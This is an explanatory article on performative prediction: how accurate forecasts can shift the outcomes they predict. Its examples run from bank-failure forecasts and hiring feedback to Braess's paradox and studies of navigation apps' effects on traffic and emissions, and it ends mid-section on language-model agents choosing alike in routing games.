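Suppose an agency forecasts the chance that banks of a certain kind will fail. If the forecast is 20% or lower, depositors ignore it and 5% of the banks fail. Between 20% and 50%, each extra percentage point on the forecast adds three points to the failure rate, because more depositors withdraw their money. Above 50%, the failure rate stays at 95%. Three forecasts come true: 5%, 27.5% and 95%. Retraining from a first forecast of 25% gives 20% and then 5%. Retraining from 30% gives 35%, 50% and then 95%. The 27.5% forecast is stable only in the formal sense, because retraining moves away from it after the slightest error. An agency that trained its first model on a crisis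 year, when 30% of banks failed, would end up forecasting 95%.

The forecasts of 5% and 95% are both calibrated and performatively optimal, and both have a squared loss of 0.0475. They score the same on every measure of accuracy introduced so far, although failures are nineteen times as common under one as under the other.

Memory can produce a similar split even if retraining ends with much the same model in both cases. In *Which Echo Chamber?*, Dong and Ratliff simulate a company that uses data on past applicants to learn whom to hire. The company sees a noisy measure of each applicant's ability and which of two groups they belong to. Both groups have the same distribution of ability, but one starts as 30% of applicants. If that group makes up more than 30% of hires, more of its members apply next time, up to half of the pool. If it makes up less, fewer apply.

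After 300 rounds, the hiring rule largely ignores group membership, whether or not it started out favouring the group. But if the rule started out unfavourable to the group, the group has dwindled in the applicant pool. An auditor who examined only the final rule would find it fairly even-handed in both cases and miss this difference.

### What stability has in its favour

A developer can reach stability without knowing the distribution map, either by retraining or, if retraining doesn't converge, by using the random mixtures described in the previous section. But to find an optimal model, the developer needs some way to learn how deploying other models would change the data.

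Perdomo also shows that calibration can lead to stability directly. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, he averages a forecaster's errors, weighting them first by how far its own forecasts are from 50% and then by how far each rival's are. If all these averages are zero, no rival has a lower loss on the same data. The forecaster can learn to meet this condition from deployment data alone. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. This is the same rate as when predictions have no influence.

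Stable forecasts are also honest when they are calibrated, because a borrower who is told 14% belongs to a group in which 14% default. Minimizing performative risk can make forecasts miscalibrated, as it did for the biased coin. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in a model where the event's probability is a weighted average of the forecast and a baseline. With a baseline of 70% and a weight of 0.3 on the forecast, a forecaster who repeats the last observed rate predicts 70%, and the event happens 70% of the time. The forecast that minimizes performative risk is 85%, and the event then happens 74.5% of the time. This lowers the loss from 0.210 to 0.201, but people hear a figure 10.5 percentage points too high.

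This comparison favors retraining in two ways. First, an accurate forecast leaves the baseline unchanged only because the model averages the forecast and the baseline, while at the invented bank, the stable score raises defaults. Second, when feedback is negative, repeating the last observed rate gives a larger error than minimizing performative risk, at least in the first round. A stable model can also be miscalibrated, as the penalized watch-time model was. And a simple model may be the best of its kind but still be wrong about particular groups.

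When a lender or hospital has to tell people their chances, calibration is a strong reason to prefer a stable model, though the reason is weaker if the forecast itself makes a bad outcome more likely.

### Checks on a settled model

Most of these checks use records that a developer can keep while retraining. Some need a small change to how the model is deployed.

1. Estimate ε and work out 2Lε/γ. If the result is wider than the range of models under consideration, the bound gives no reason to think that the settled model is near the best one.

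2. Compare each past model's loss on the data collected while it was in use. These figures estimate performative risk without any further experiment. If they rise from round to round while the training losses look good, retraining may be moving towards a worse model, although a change in outside conditions can have the same effect.

3. Estimate b and s separately for each kind of case with the two-retraining method, then compare the ranking by s with the ranking by prediction. This has to use models from before the predictions settled, since afterwards there are no changes to compare. A developer who didn't keep them can vary some predictions slightly and measure the response.

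4. Try a different starting model in a separate region or market, if the risk to people there is acceptable. Refitting the current data from a new random starting point doesn't test for other stable models, because the deployed model has already shaped those data.

5. Check loss, calibration and the number of people for each group. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, show that stable models can have very unequal losses between groups, and that common fairness methods may fail or stop retraining from settling. Falling numbers matter even when the remaining members get accurate predictions, as in the hiring simulation.

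6. Measure welfare directly, for example in defaults, bank failures or the money people keep, and compare it with a similar place or period without the model. In the bank-failure example, this is the only check on the list that shows 95% to be worse than 5%.

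## How accurate route advice can slow every driver

In the collective-risk game, a perfectly accurate forecast could leave everyone worse off. The same can happen in road traffic, which is easier to work through because only travel time is at stake. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey take longer. A navigation app that learns from its users' journeys can lead them to this result with forecasts that are exactly right.

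### Braess's network

*Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) presents a version in which 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same end, through either town A or town B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes (number of drivers on it)/100 minutes, and a wide road, which takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and second on the route through B. If 2,000 drivers take each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

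Now suppose a link opens from A to B that takes no time to drive, so that a driver can use both narrow roads and neither wide one. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one. So every driver takes the narrow road to A, the link, and the narrow road from B, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. That is 15 minutes longer than before the link opened, but no driver can save time by going back to an old route alone, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

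A *user equilibrium* is a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by changing route alone. Before the link opens, drivers split evenly between the old routes, and afterwards they all take the link. A *system optimum* is a pattern with the lowest average travel time. With the link open, this puts 500 drivers on the link and splits the rest evenly between the old routes. Those 500 take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 take 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. The *price of anarchy* is the average time at the user equilibrium divided by the average at the system optimum. Here it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Before the link opens it is 1, because the even split is also the system optimum.

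### An app that learns from these drivers

Suppose all 4,000 drivers use an app that forecasts each route's time by adding up the previous day's times on its roads, and everyone takes the route with the lowest forecast. On the day the link opens, the app's latest records show 20 minutes on each narrow road. It forecasts 40 minutes by the link and 65 by either old route. Everyone takes the link, and the journey takes 80 minutes. After retraining, the app forecasts 80 minutes by the link and 85 by the old routes. Everyone takes the link again, and the journey still takes 80 minutes.

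From then on, retraining changes nothing, so the app is performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal, since its error is zero. Its advice is right for each driver too, because anyone who switched to an old route would take 85 minutes, as the app forecasts. But every driver's trip was 15 minutes shorter before the link opened.

The outcome is the same if drivers switch gradually. The table is calculated as if half the drivers on the link came from each of the two old routes.

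| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by an old route | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The link is faster in every row, so an accurate app keeps recommending it. A driver who switches to it when 3,000 people already use it saves 10 minutes but adds a hundredth of a minute to the journeys of 3,500 others, or 35 minutes in total. A forecast of the driver's own travel time doesn't include that delay. Once more than 2,500 drivers use the link, even their journeys take longer than before it opened.

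An app that left the link off its map would forecast 65 minutes for each old route. If the drivers didn't know about the link either, this forecast would be just as accurate, and everyone would get home 15 minutes sooner. This outcome would be fragile, though, because the first driver to discover the link would save 25 minutes by using it.

### Why yesterday's times can keep traffic swinging

The app settled after one retraining because the link is the fastest choice however many people use it. If the link closes, the same app may never settle. Suppose 2,100 drivers go through A one day and 1,900 through B, so the routes take 66 and 64 minutes. The next day the app sends everyone through B, which then takes 85 minutes, while the empty route through A would take 45. The day after, the app predicts 45 minutes through A and sends everyone that way, but the journey again takes 85. If the app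 keeps switching everyone between the routes, every journey will take 85 minutes, when an even split would take 65.

Forecasts based on the average of all past days become steadier, approaching 65 minutes for both routes. But every driver still takes the route with the slightly lower forecast, so the traffic stays unsteady and each journey still takes 85 minutes.

Traffic settles only if few enough drivers respond to the forecast. An excess of 50 drivers over an even split makes a route one minute slower than the other. Suppose each minute of forecast advantage attracts k drivers beyond an even split. Each day's imbalance is then −k/50 times the previous day's. With k at 25, an excess of 100 drivers through A becomes an excess of 50 through B, then 25 through A, and dies out. With k at 100, the imbalance doubles every day until everyone is on the same route. The imbalance grows when −k/50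 is below −1, which is the same threshold as for the feedback coefficient in Section 2.

*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) describes earlier simulations of two equal routes in which all drivers saw the latest journey times and switched together from one route to the other. A journey time is already out of date when the app publishes it, because the driver who was timed met those conditions earlier in the trip.

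Route advice based on live data can send drivers in circles within a single journey. Graf, Harks and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, study drivers who reconsider their route at every junction, on roads where a queue forms when more cars arrive than the road can handle. In what they call a *dynamic prediction equilibrium*, drivers only enter a road if it is on the route predicted to be fastest at that moment, even if the prediction is wrong. Drivers can end up circling when predictions are made as if current queues will stay the same. The researchers cite an example with only two pairs of origins and destinations in which traffic cycles for ever. This can't happen with perfect foresight, since driving in a circle only adds time.

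Graf and colleagues prove that a dynamic prediction equilibrium exists if the predictions change continuously with the queues, use only past data, and never imply that a car could leave a road sooner by entering it later. The proof assumes a fixed prediction method, so it doesn't show that an app retrained on the resulting traffic would settle.

*Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and Markl, 2024) adds random errors to the predictions, so different drivers can see different routes as the fastest. Under natural assumptions about the errors, exactly one equilibrium exists. In the two-route example, errors like these would lower k, because a small difference between the forecasts would no longer send every driver to the same route.

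### When learning a route makes drivers slower

The link in Braess's network is new to everyone, whereas navigation apps more often tell some drivers about roads that others already use. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving each group of drivers a list of the roads it knows. At equilibrium, each group uses only the fastest routes it can build from its list. The *informational Braess paradox* occurs when one group learns of more roads, the other groups' lists stay the same, and the first group's trips take longer as a result.

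Their main example can be pictured as a town with two roads in, two roads out and a bypass. The figures below are theirs, scaled to thousands of drivers and to minutes. The 3,250 commuters know entry 2, exit 1 and the bypass, while the 1,000 residents know entry 1, exit 2 and the bypass. An app then shows the commuters entry 1.

| Road | Minutes with x thousand drivers | Drivers before | Drivers after |
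|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 5x | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Entry 2 | 7.5 + 10x | 750 | 0 |
| Exit 1 | 13.3x | 750 | 1,500 |
| Exit 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bypass | 10x | 2,500 | 2,750 |

Before the change, every journey takes 25 minutes. Entry 1 followed by exit 1 would take only 15, so commuters start using it. As entry 1 fills up, the residents move to the bypass, where most of the commuters already are. At the new equilibrium, every journey takes 27.5 minutes, including for the commuters who received the extra information.

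Some network shapes rule this out, whatever the travel times and whatever each group knows. A network is safe if every route has at least one road that no other route uses, or if it consists of several such networks joined end to end. The town would qualify without its bypass, because it would be one pair of parallel roads followed by another. It doesn't qualify with the bypass, because the route by entry 1 and exit 1 shares both its roads with other routes. Braess's network also fails, because the theorem treats roads as two-way. Drivers could therefore also cross the link from B to A, which leaves no route with a road to itself.

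Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the basic shape is safe by assuming that the group that learned ends up slower and deriving a contradiction:

1. Sort the routes into those that have become slower and those that haven't. Any group that ended up slower used only the first kind before, because it could still take any route that hadn't become slower.
2. Any group that didn't end up slower now avoids the first kind, because those routes take longer than the group's old travel time.
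3. So the total traffic on the slower routes can't have risen, and the total on the others can't have fallen.
4. If the routes are simply parallel roads, at least one of the "slower" roads now carries no more traffic than before, so it can't have become slower. An argument by induction extends this to every network in which each route has a road of its own.

The proof also requires that at least one group doesn't end up slower. This shape guarantees that, but in the town with a bypass, both groups end up slower. When networks are joined end to end, their travel times add up, so the researchers can apply the proof to each one.

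On every other shape, some combination of travel times and drivers' knowledge of the roads produces the paradox. The researchers expect few real road networks to have a safe shape, so they conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. They don't establish how likely the harmful combinations are, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular city has the problem. They also prove that a weaker requirement is enough in one common case. If all other drivers already know every road and the last group learns them all, that group can't end up slower on any network built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The town with its bypass is such a network, so the app would not have slowed the commuters if the residents had already known every road and the app had shown the commuters all of them.

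Limited knowledge of the roads doesn't worsen the worst case for drivers as a whole. If each road's travel time rises linearly with traffic, the average travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest average possible given what each group knows. The same limit applies when everyone knows every road. A single group can exceed it, and in one example a group's journeys take twice as long as they would under the routing that minimizes the average for all drivers.

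A safe network shape protects only the drivers who learn something. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (Alqithami, 2026) gives an example with two parallel roads. The first always takes 1 unit of time, and the second takes a time equal to the share of drivers on it. If everyone knows both roads, everyone takes the second and needs 1 unit. If half the drivers don't remember the second road, they take the first and still need 1 unit, but the other half need only 0.5. Reminding the forgetful drivers doesn't shorten their trips, and it doubles the others' travel time. Alqithami proves that any network with at least two routes can have travel times for which telling drivers about more routes raises the average travel time.

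### Simulated drivers with app-style information

These results assume that traffic reaches an equilibrium, which might not happen when real drivers have imperfect information. Bittihn and Schadschneider tested this assumption on Braess's network with a traffic model in which each car occupies one cell of a road and moves forward only when the next cell is empty. The cars drove from start to end repeatedly. Drivers chose a route at random 10% of the time and otherwise aimed for the fastest. In some runs they relied on their own last 30 trips, and in others on app-style forecasts calculated from the number of cars currently on each road.

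The researchers chose two cases in which the new road should help at equilibrium and two in which it should cause the paradox. Times are in simulation steps, and the last two columns show how travel times changed when the road opened.

| Cars | New road (cells) | Equilibrium time without and with the road | Drivers using memory | Drivers using forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 97 | 692, 615 | Faster | Faster |
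| 154 | 339 | 691, 670 | Faster | Slower |
| 248 | 37 | 764, 978 | Slower | Slower |
| 712 | 218 | 1,991, 2,177 | Slower | Slower on two of three routes |

Forecasts didn't remove the paradox in either case where the theory predicted it, and in the second row they turned an expected gain into a loss. Drivers there kept switching routes instead of settling, and forecast errors reached almost 30%. With 248 cars, the errors sometimes exceeded 100%. The forecasting formula ignores queues at junctions, so a commercial app would probably do better in the second row. Better forecasts wouldn't help in the last two rows, where travel at equilibrium is slower with the new road.

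A follow-up, *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020), mixed the two kinds of driver in the 248-car case, with forecast users making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of drivers. The new road slowed traffic in every mix. A trip took about 764 steps without it, and between 895 and 978 on the main routes with it. More drivers switched routes as the share using forecasts rose. When all drivers used forecasts, about half changed route each time round.

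In *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022), Zhuang, Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more detailed simulation of a small street grid with stop signs. Each car followed real-time predictions based on the positions and speeds of the other cars. Adding a street shortened journeys in light traffic but lengthened them in heavy traffic, by an average of 10% to 16% depending on block length. The predictions didn't prevent the paradox, but because every car used them, the simulation can't show whether they made it worse.

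### Is the forecast to blame?

When every driver in Braess's network knows about the link, selfish routing does all the harm, and the forecast only shows drivers a choice they would have made anyway. The link is the fastest choice whatever the others do, so their trips would take 80 minutes even without an app. In the simulations, memory alone was enough to produce the paradox. Bittihn and Schadschneider also describe a laboratory experiment in which people repeatedly chose routes through Braess's network. The participants saw past travel times but no forecasts, and they too reached the slower equilibrium.

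But the argument assumes that drivers already know the route. Suppose the link is a back street that only 500 of the 4,000 drivers know about. Their trip takes 45 minutes and everyone else's takes 67.5, which happens to give the lowest possible average. An app then shows the street to everyone, and all 4,000 trips take 80 minutes. The drivers were just as selfish before, so it was the app's information that added about 15 minutes to the average trip.

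A shared forecast can also slow drivers by sending them all the same way, even where selfish routing does no harm. With the link closed, an even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, and every journey takes 65 minutes. The app that used yesterday's times sent everyone down the same route, which made every journey 20 minutes longer. The 154-car simulation is the nearest evidence for this effect. The network and the drivers' aims were the same in both runs, but the new road helped drivers who relied on memory and slowed those who shared a forecast. Memory probably worked better because each driver remembered different trips, so they didn't all switch routes at once.

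The two harms need different remedies. An app can stop the swings by sending half its users each way, and nobody has a reason to ignore the advice, because both routes take 65 minutes. Reaching the system optimum with the link open is harder, because the app would have to keep 3,500 drivers on routes that take 67.5 minutes when any one of them could save about 22 minutes by using the link.

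## What studies of navigation apps have found

Braess's network proves that accurate route advice can slow every driver, but it does not show that this happens in any real city. Most of the evidence about real cities comes from simulations, because nobody can switch off every navigation app in a city to see how traffic changes. Other evidence includes a large field experiment that Google researchers published in 2026, as well as traffic detector data and local complaints about particular roads.

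### Savings for users in Salt Lake City

*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated a December day in 2020 on 45,000 road segments in Salt Lake City. In the baseline, cars followed routes that Google had recorded drivers taking between the same parts of the city. For each hour, the researchers, most of them at Google, then randomly picked as many cars as there were requests for Google Maps directions. They moved each of these cars to the fastest of Google Maps' suggested routes, based on traffic conditions that they updated every ten minutes.

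On average, the routed cars saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. Among cars whose route changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%, which implies that about half the routed cars were already on the fastest route.

These figures cover only the cars that received the advice. The other cars kept their old routes, and the paper doesn't report whether their trips became faster or slower. Advice can save its users time and still increase total travel time, as happens on Braess's network once the link is busy.

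The researchers probably underestimated how much time app users saved. Some drivers in the baseline must already have been following an app, and the simulated advice stopped at departure, whereas a real app can change the route during the trip. The researchers also left out trips longer than 20 minutes to avoid overstating the benefit. However, the simulated trip times differed from real ones by about 17% outside the peak and 25% during it. Errors that affect both scenarios partly cancel out, but the estimated saving of 6.5% is small compared with these errors.

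### Raising adoption in Florence, Milan and Rome

The Salt Lake City study used only one *adoption rate*, the share of drivers who follow the app. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) tested rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers simulated the morning peak in three Italian cities, using GPS records from private cars to estimate where trips start and end. The recommended routes came from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox, and TomTom's fastest, shortest and eco-routing options. The researchers ran the simulation ten times at each rate with different drivers following the app, in both light and heavy traffic.

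Drivers without the app looked for the fastest route but misjudged it. To simulate this, the researchers multiplied the travel time on each road by a random factor between 1 and 5 before choosing a driver's route. The results were similar when the upper limit was 3 or 7.

At high adoption, drivers collectively used fewer roads. The researchers measured this with *route diversity*, the number of road segments that at least one car uses. It rose by at most about 1% while adoption was low, then began to fall somewhere between 25% and 50% adoption. At full adoption, it was lower than with no app by 12% to 14% in Florence, 4% to 7% in Milan, and 10% to 14% in Rome. Having drivers use a mix of services made little difference, because the services often recommend the same roads.

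The effect on CO2 depended on the city, the service and the amount of traffic. All changes in the table are relative to no adoption.

| City | CO2 in light traffic at full adoption | CO2 in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 2% to 5% lower | Lowest at 70–80% adoption, after which the gains shrink |
| Milan | 7% to 11% lower | Google Maps and TomTom: 19% to 22% lower at full adoption. Bing and Mapbox: about 12% lower at 60–70% adoption, after which the gains shrink |
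| Rome | Between 3.7% lower and 2.4% higher | About 3% lower on average at each service's best adoption rate, which ranges from 20% to 70%. At high adoption, four services raise emissions, by 0.5% to 9.1% |

High adoption therefore doesn't always do harm. Four of the six options still gave large savings in Milan when everyone used them. Cornacchia and colleagues link the differences between cities to how busy the recommended roads already were. In Milan, the services moved traffic to several lightly used main roads. In Florence, they moved it to an arterial road that had some spare capacity but eventually filled up. In Rome, they added traffic to major roads that were already busy.

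In a simpler simulation, all cars shared one origin and one destination on a ten-by-ten grid of identical streets. Higher adoption reduced route diversity, but emissions kept falling. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first in the middle of the grid, emissions fell at first and then levelled off. So concentrating traffic on fewer roads doesn't necessarily raise emissions, but it can where streams of traffic get in each other's way.

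The researchers asked the services for routes in typical traffic, so the recommendations didn't change when queues formed in the simulation. A live service would send some drivers around those queues, which could make full adoption less harmful than these results suggest. Cornacchia and colleagues expect the real effect to be larger, because advice and traffic continually influence each other. Their simulation can't show which is right, because it never updates or retrains the services.

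### Why eco-routing follows the same pattern

TomTom's eco-routing option balances travel time against fuel use, but its emissions results followed much the same pattern as those of the other options. Eco-routing chooses a good route for each trip separately, and a route that is clean for one car may not be clean when thousands take it.

An invented example shows how the benefit can fade and then reverse. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads. On the long road, each car emits 1,500 grams of CO2 regardless of traffic. On the short road, each car emits 1,000 grams plus 1 gram for every car on it. Drivers without the app take the long road. The app recommends the short road to all its users because its records come from a time when hardly anyone used that road.

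| Adoption rate | Grams per car on the short road | Average grams per car |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1,500 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 1,437.5 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 75% | 1,750 | 1,687.5 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With live data, the app would stop recommending the short road once 500 cars were on it, because both roads would then be equally clean. That would prevent the increase in emissions but leave no saving. To keep the saving, the app would have to stop at 250 cars. The next driver would still emit 249 grams less by taking the short road, but would add 1 gram to the emissions of each of the 250 cars already there. An eco-router that compares routes one trip at a time leaves out those 250 grams.

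Adding some randomness to the suggested routes may help reduce urban emissions, according to simulations in *Navigation services and urban sustainability* (Nanni and Pappalardo, 2023). In the example, an app that everyone uses could keep average emissions close to their minimum by sending each driver down the short road with a probability of 25%.

### Informed and uninformed drivers

In *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, Thai, Laurent and Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, model Los Angeles traffic to study how apps change the roads drivers choose. The model has two kinds of driver. Routed drivers take the quickest route. Non-routed drivers know less about the network and current traffic, so they favour highways and other large roads. The researchers calculate a traffic pattern in which no driver prefers another route, and repeat this for different shares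 of routed drivers. They conclude that routed drivers place a heavy load on small residential streets.

*The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) measures how far traffic is from a user equilibrium by the average time a driver could save by switching routes while everyone else kept theirs. On a simplified Los Angeles network, this potential saving falls steadily to zero as more drivers use apps. Apps therefore move traffic towards a user equilibrium, which may be better or worse than the traffic pattern without them. Cabannes illustrates both outcomes with two versions of Braess's network. Wider app use shortens everyone's trip in one version and lengthens everyone's trip in the other, even for drivers without the app.

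The advantage of having an app can also disappear as more people use one. Between one pair of places in the Los Angeles model, a side road stops being a shortcut once more than 35% of drivers use apps. In a more detailed simulation of the I-210 freeway, Cabannes found that if the apps' predictions ignored the apps' own effect on traffic, they became less useful above about 30% app use.

### Queues that the travel time leaves out

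Many routing models let any number of cars enter a road. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) adds a limit and finds that app users can create a queue of cars waiting to enter. In its example, 2,100 cars an hour choose between a short road with a capacity of 900 an hour and a longer one with a capacity of 1,800. Drivers without the app take the short road 33% of the time, whatever the traffic, while app users tend to pick whichever road is currently faster.

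Suppose the share of app users is α, and all of them choose the short road while it remains faster. The number of cars an hour that try to enter it is then

693 × (1 − α) + 2,100 × α = 693 + 1,407α.

The number of cars trying to enter the short road reaches its capacity when α is about 15%. At 30%, about 1,115 cars an hour try to enter, so 215 of them join a queue at the start every hour. The two roads together could carry all the traffic, but the app keeps recommending the short one because the travel time it uses excludes the wait to get onto that road. The queue's growth rate stops rising only when enough drivers have left the longer road to make it as fast as the short one.

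When traffic is lighter, at 1,500 cars an hour, no queue forms at any adoption rate. If app users reliably follow the advice, average travel time is lowest when about 28% of drivers have the app. At about 30%, both roads take equally long, and further adoption changes nothing.

Toso and colleagues checked the 2,100-car case in a simulator that moves each car individually. A queue again built up at the origin, though it levelled off instead of growing without limit. Total travel time on the two roads fell at high adoption, but only because fewer cars entered them. An analyst who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the app was helping. The model is simple, with only two roads. A real app that included the wait at the origin in its forecast would send more drivers down the longer road.

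### Traffic records and local incidents

Some real traffic data are consistent with the Berkeley models. Cabannes reports that weekday peak traffic leaving the I-210 at one exit in Arcadia, near Los Angeles, roughly tripled between March 2014 and March 2017. From 2014 to 2015, trips on alternative routes near the freeway became about 20% slower, while travel times on the freeway hardly changed. At busy times, the freeway and the side routes took about equally long, as they would at a user equilibrium.

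Cabannes thinks apps probably caused the extra traffic at the exit, but the detectors only count cars. They can't identify which drivers use an app or track their whole trips. If apps had only moved a fixed number of cars off the freeway, freeway traffic should have sped up. It didn't, so growth in total traffic may explain part of the change.

Several cities and towns have reported harm from drivers taking shortcuts through residential areas. Los Angeles recorded several crashes on Baxter Street, which is very steep. Leonia, New Jersey, reported a death on Fort Lee Road and restricted access for non-residents. Fremont, California, had heavy through traffic on Mission Boulevard, so it put up stop signs, built speed bumps and changed its traffic signals to make the route less attractive. These measures also work on drivers who follow an app, because the app recommends a shortcut less often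 when it is slower.

These documented incidents are good evidence that through traffic can harm particular neighbourhoods, but we can't estimate the net effect of apps from them. This is partly because residents complain when their street gains traffic, but people rarely report that their street is quieter or that they got home five minutes sooner. It is also hard to establish how many of the drivers would have found the same shortcut without an app.

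### Changing the routes in ten US cities

Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe the first large field experiment in using a navigation app to reduce congestion. The journal *Nature Cities* published the study as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. The experiment ran for six months in ten large US cities. In each city, the researchers selected about 100 road segments that had regularly been congested or very busy. They added a penalty to those segments in Google Maps' route comparisons, so that the app preferred another route if it took about as long and used similar kinds of road. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of the trips that Google observed.

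The researchers used a *switchback* design, in which a whole city alternates between two versions of a system. Google Maps used the modified routing throughout a city on some days and its ordinary routing on others, and the researchers compared traffic on the two kinds of day.

Assigning individual drivers at random, the more familiar approach, would have given a misleading answer. Suppose that diverting some drivers cuts the time through a bottleneck from 20 minutes to 19, while the diverted drivers take 20 minutes by another road. Comparing drivers on the same day would make the diversion appear to add a minute, although nobody's trip has become longer. Comparing days with and without the diversion would correctly show that the diverted drivers lost no time and everyone else saved a minute.

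A weakness of switchback designs is that one day can affect the next. A driver who discovers a good alternative on a treatment day may use it again on an ordinary day, and the app's traffic records may also carry over. Both would make the two kinds of day more alike, so the experiment might understate the effect. Alternating days also leave people little time to change long-term habits, such as when they travel or whether they drive.

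Across the ten cities, speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%, and the rate of fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across the much larger set of all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the morning and afternoon peaks. The second result is more important, because diverting cars from a bottleneck almost always speeds up traffic there. In Atlanta, the modified routing moved traffic from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, adding a little to each.

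Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes at length from the news site SFGate, reports that travel times fell by 0.7%, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip. It also reports that in cities such as Los Angeles, where the experiment targeted highways, speeds on those highways rose by about 4.6%. SFGate reports that about 1,000 metric tons of CO2 are saved a year, but Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons per city per year. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed city authorities or the diverted drivers.

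The result suggests that Google Maps' ordinary routing causes some avoidable congestion. That routing sent drivers through bottlenecks even when another route would have taken them about as long and delayed other people less. The experiment doesn't establish how much congestion is avoidable, because the researchers changed few trips and kept to routes with similar travel times. Çolak, Lima and González, in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, had used a model of centralized routing to predict that giving moderate weight to the common good would be enough to save drivers significant time collectively.

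Larger diversions might not bring proportionally larger gains. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of both the experiment and the Berkeley model of Los Angeles, told SFGate that if traffic improved too much, more people would start driving and cancel the benefit. He gave this as the reason for keeping the changes small.

The experiment also doesn't test a world without apps, since drivers had Google Maps on both kinds of day. Its results could have been the same whether ordinary navigation apps shorten the average trip or lengthen it. The experiment supports changing how an app chooses routes, but it doesn't show whether a city would be better off with fewer people using one.

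### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they included different amounts of traffic. On a quiet road, an extra car hardly delays anyone, so the quickest route for one driver is usually good for everyone. When a road is near capacity, a few cars more or fewer can change speeds a lot. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that New York's toll for entering its central business district raised speeds there by 11%, and they attribute the size of such gains to small reductions in traffic. This sensitivity also helps explain how the ten-city experiment could improve speeds by changing so few trips, and why sending too many drivers to a busy road does so much harm in the simulations of Rome.

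The Salt Lake City simulation used the lighter traffic of the pandemic, and Arora and colleagues expected the benefits to grow as congestion returned. The Milan simulations partly support this expectation, since savings were largest in heavy traffic. But savings also faded most often in heavy traffic as adoption rose.

The adoption rate at which harm begins varies. In Rome, the best rate for emissions ranged from 20% to 70% depending on the service, while in the example from Toso and colleagues a queue began to form at about 15%. A city would therefore need to know how many drivers follow the advice on its own busy roads. Counts of app users or requests for directions are only a rough guide, because some people check a route and then ignore it.

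The studies also differ in what they assume drivers would do without an app, and this can determine the direction of the result. In the Italian simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, drivers without an app misjudge travel times at random, so many wander onto minor roads. Apps then move traffic onto highways and main roads, whose share of Florence's emissions rises from 18% with no adoption to 36% at full adoption. In the Berkeley model by Thai and colleagues, drivers without an app prefer large roads, and apps move traffic onto residential streets. Each finding partly follows from its assumption, and the records from the I-210 fit the Berkeley assumption better, at least for commuters who would otherwise stay on a freeway.

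The studies measure different outcomes. The 6.5% saving in Salt Lake City is for app users, the Italian emissions figures are averages over all simulated cars, and the main results of the ten-city experiment are road speeds. All of these could improve while a residential street became more dangerous. None of the studies estimates how apps affect crashes, the most serious harm that Los Angeles and Leonia reported.

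## Testing advice that many people or agents receive at once

Developers usually test an adviser on one user at a time, which can miss the effects that users have on one another. For example, a navigation app's tip about an empty road helps one driver, but if everyone receives it, the road fills up. This happens even if the tip is correct when the app sends it and nobody's preferences change.

The problem is harder when AI agents choose on people's behalf, because copies of one model tend to choose alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name any city, color, letter and so on. With no reward for matching or differing, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions rewarded different answers, the rates fell to 27% for copies of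 a model and 4% for people.

Two copies of a deterministic model that receive the same input always make the same choice, so they fail any task that rewards them for differing. They can succeed only if their inputs differ or they randomize. If each picked at random from n equally likely options, they would differ with probability (n − 1)/n. Ballestero and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made the models agree less often, but they still did worse than people.

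### Fifty agents on two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested how this similarity affects traffic. Their game has two identical roads. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip takes

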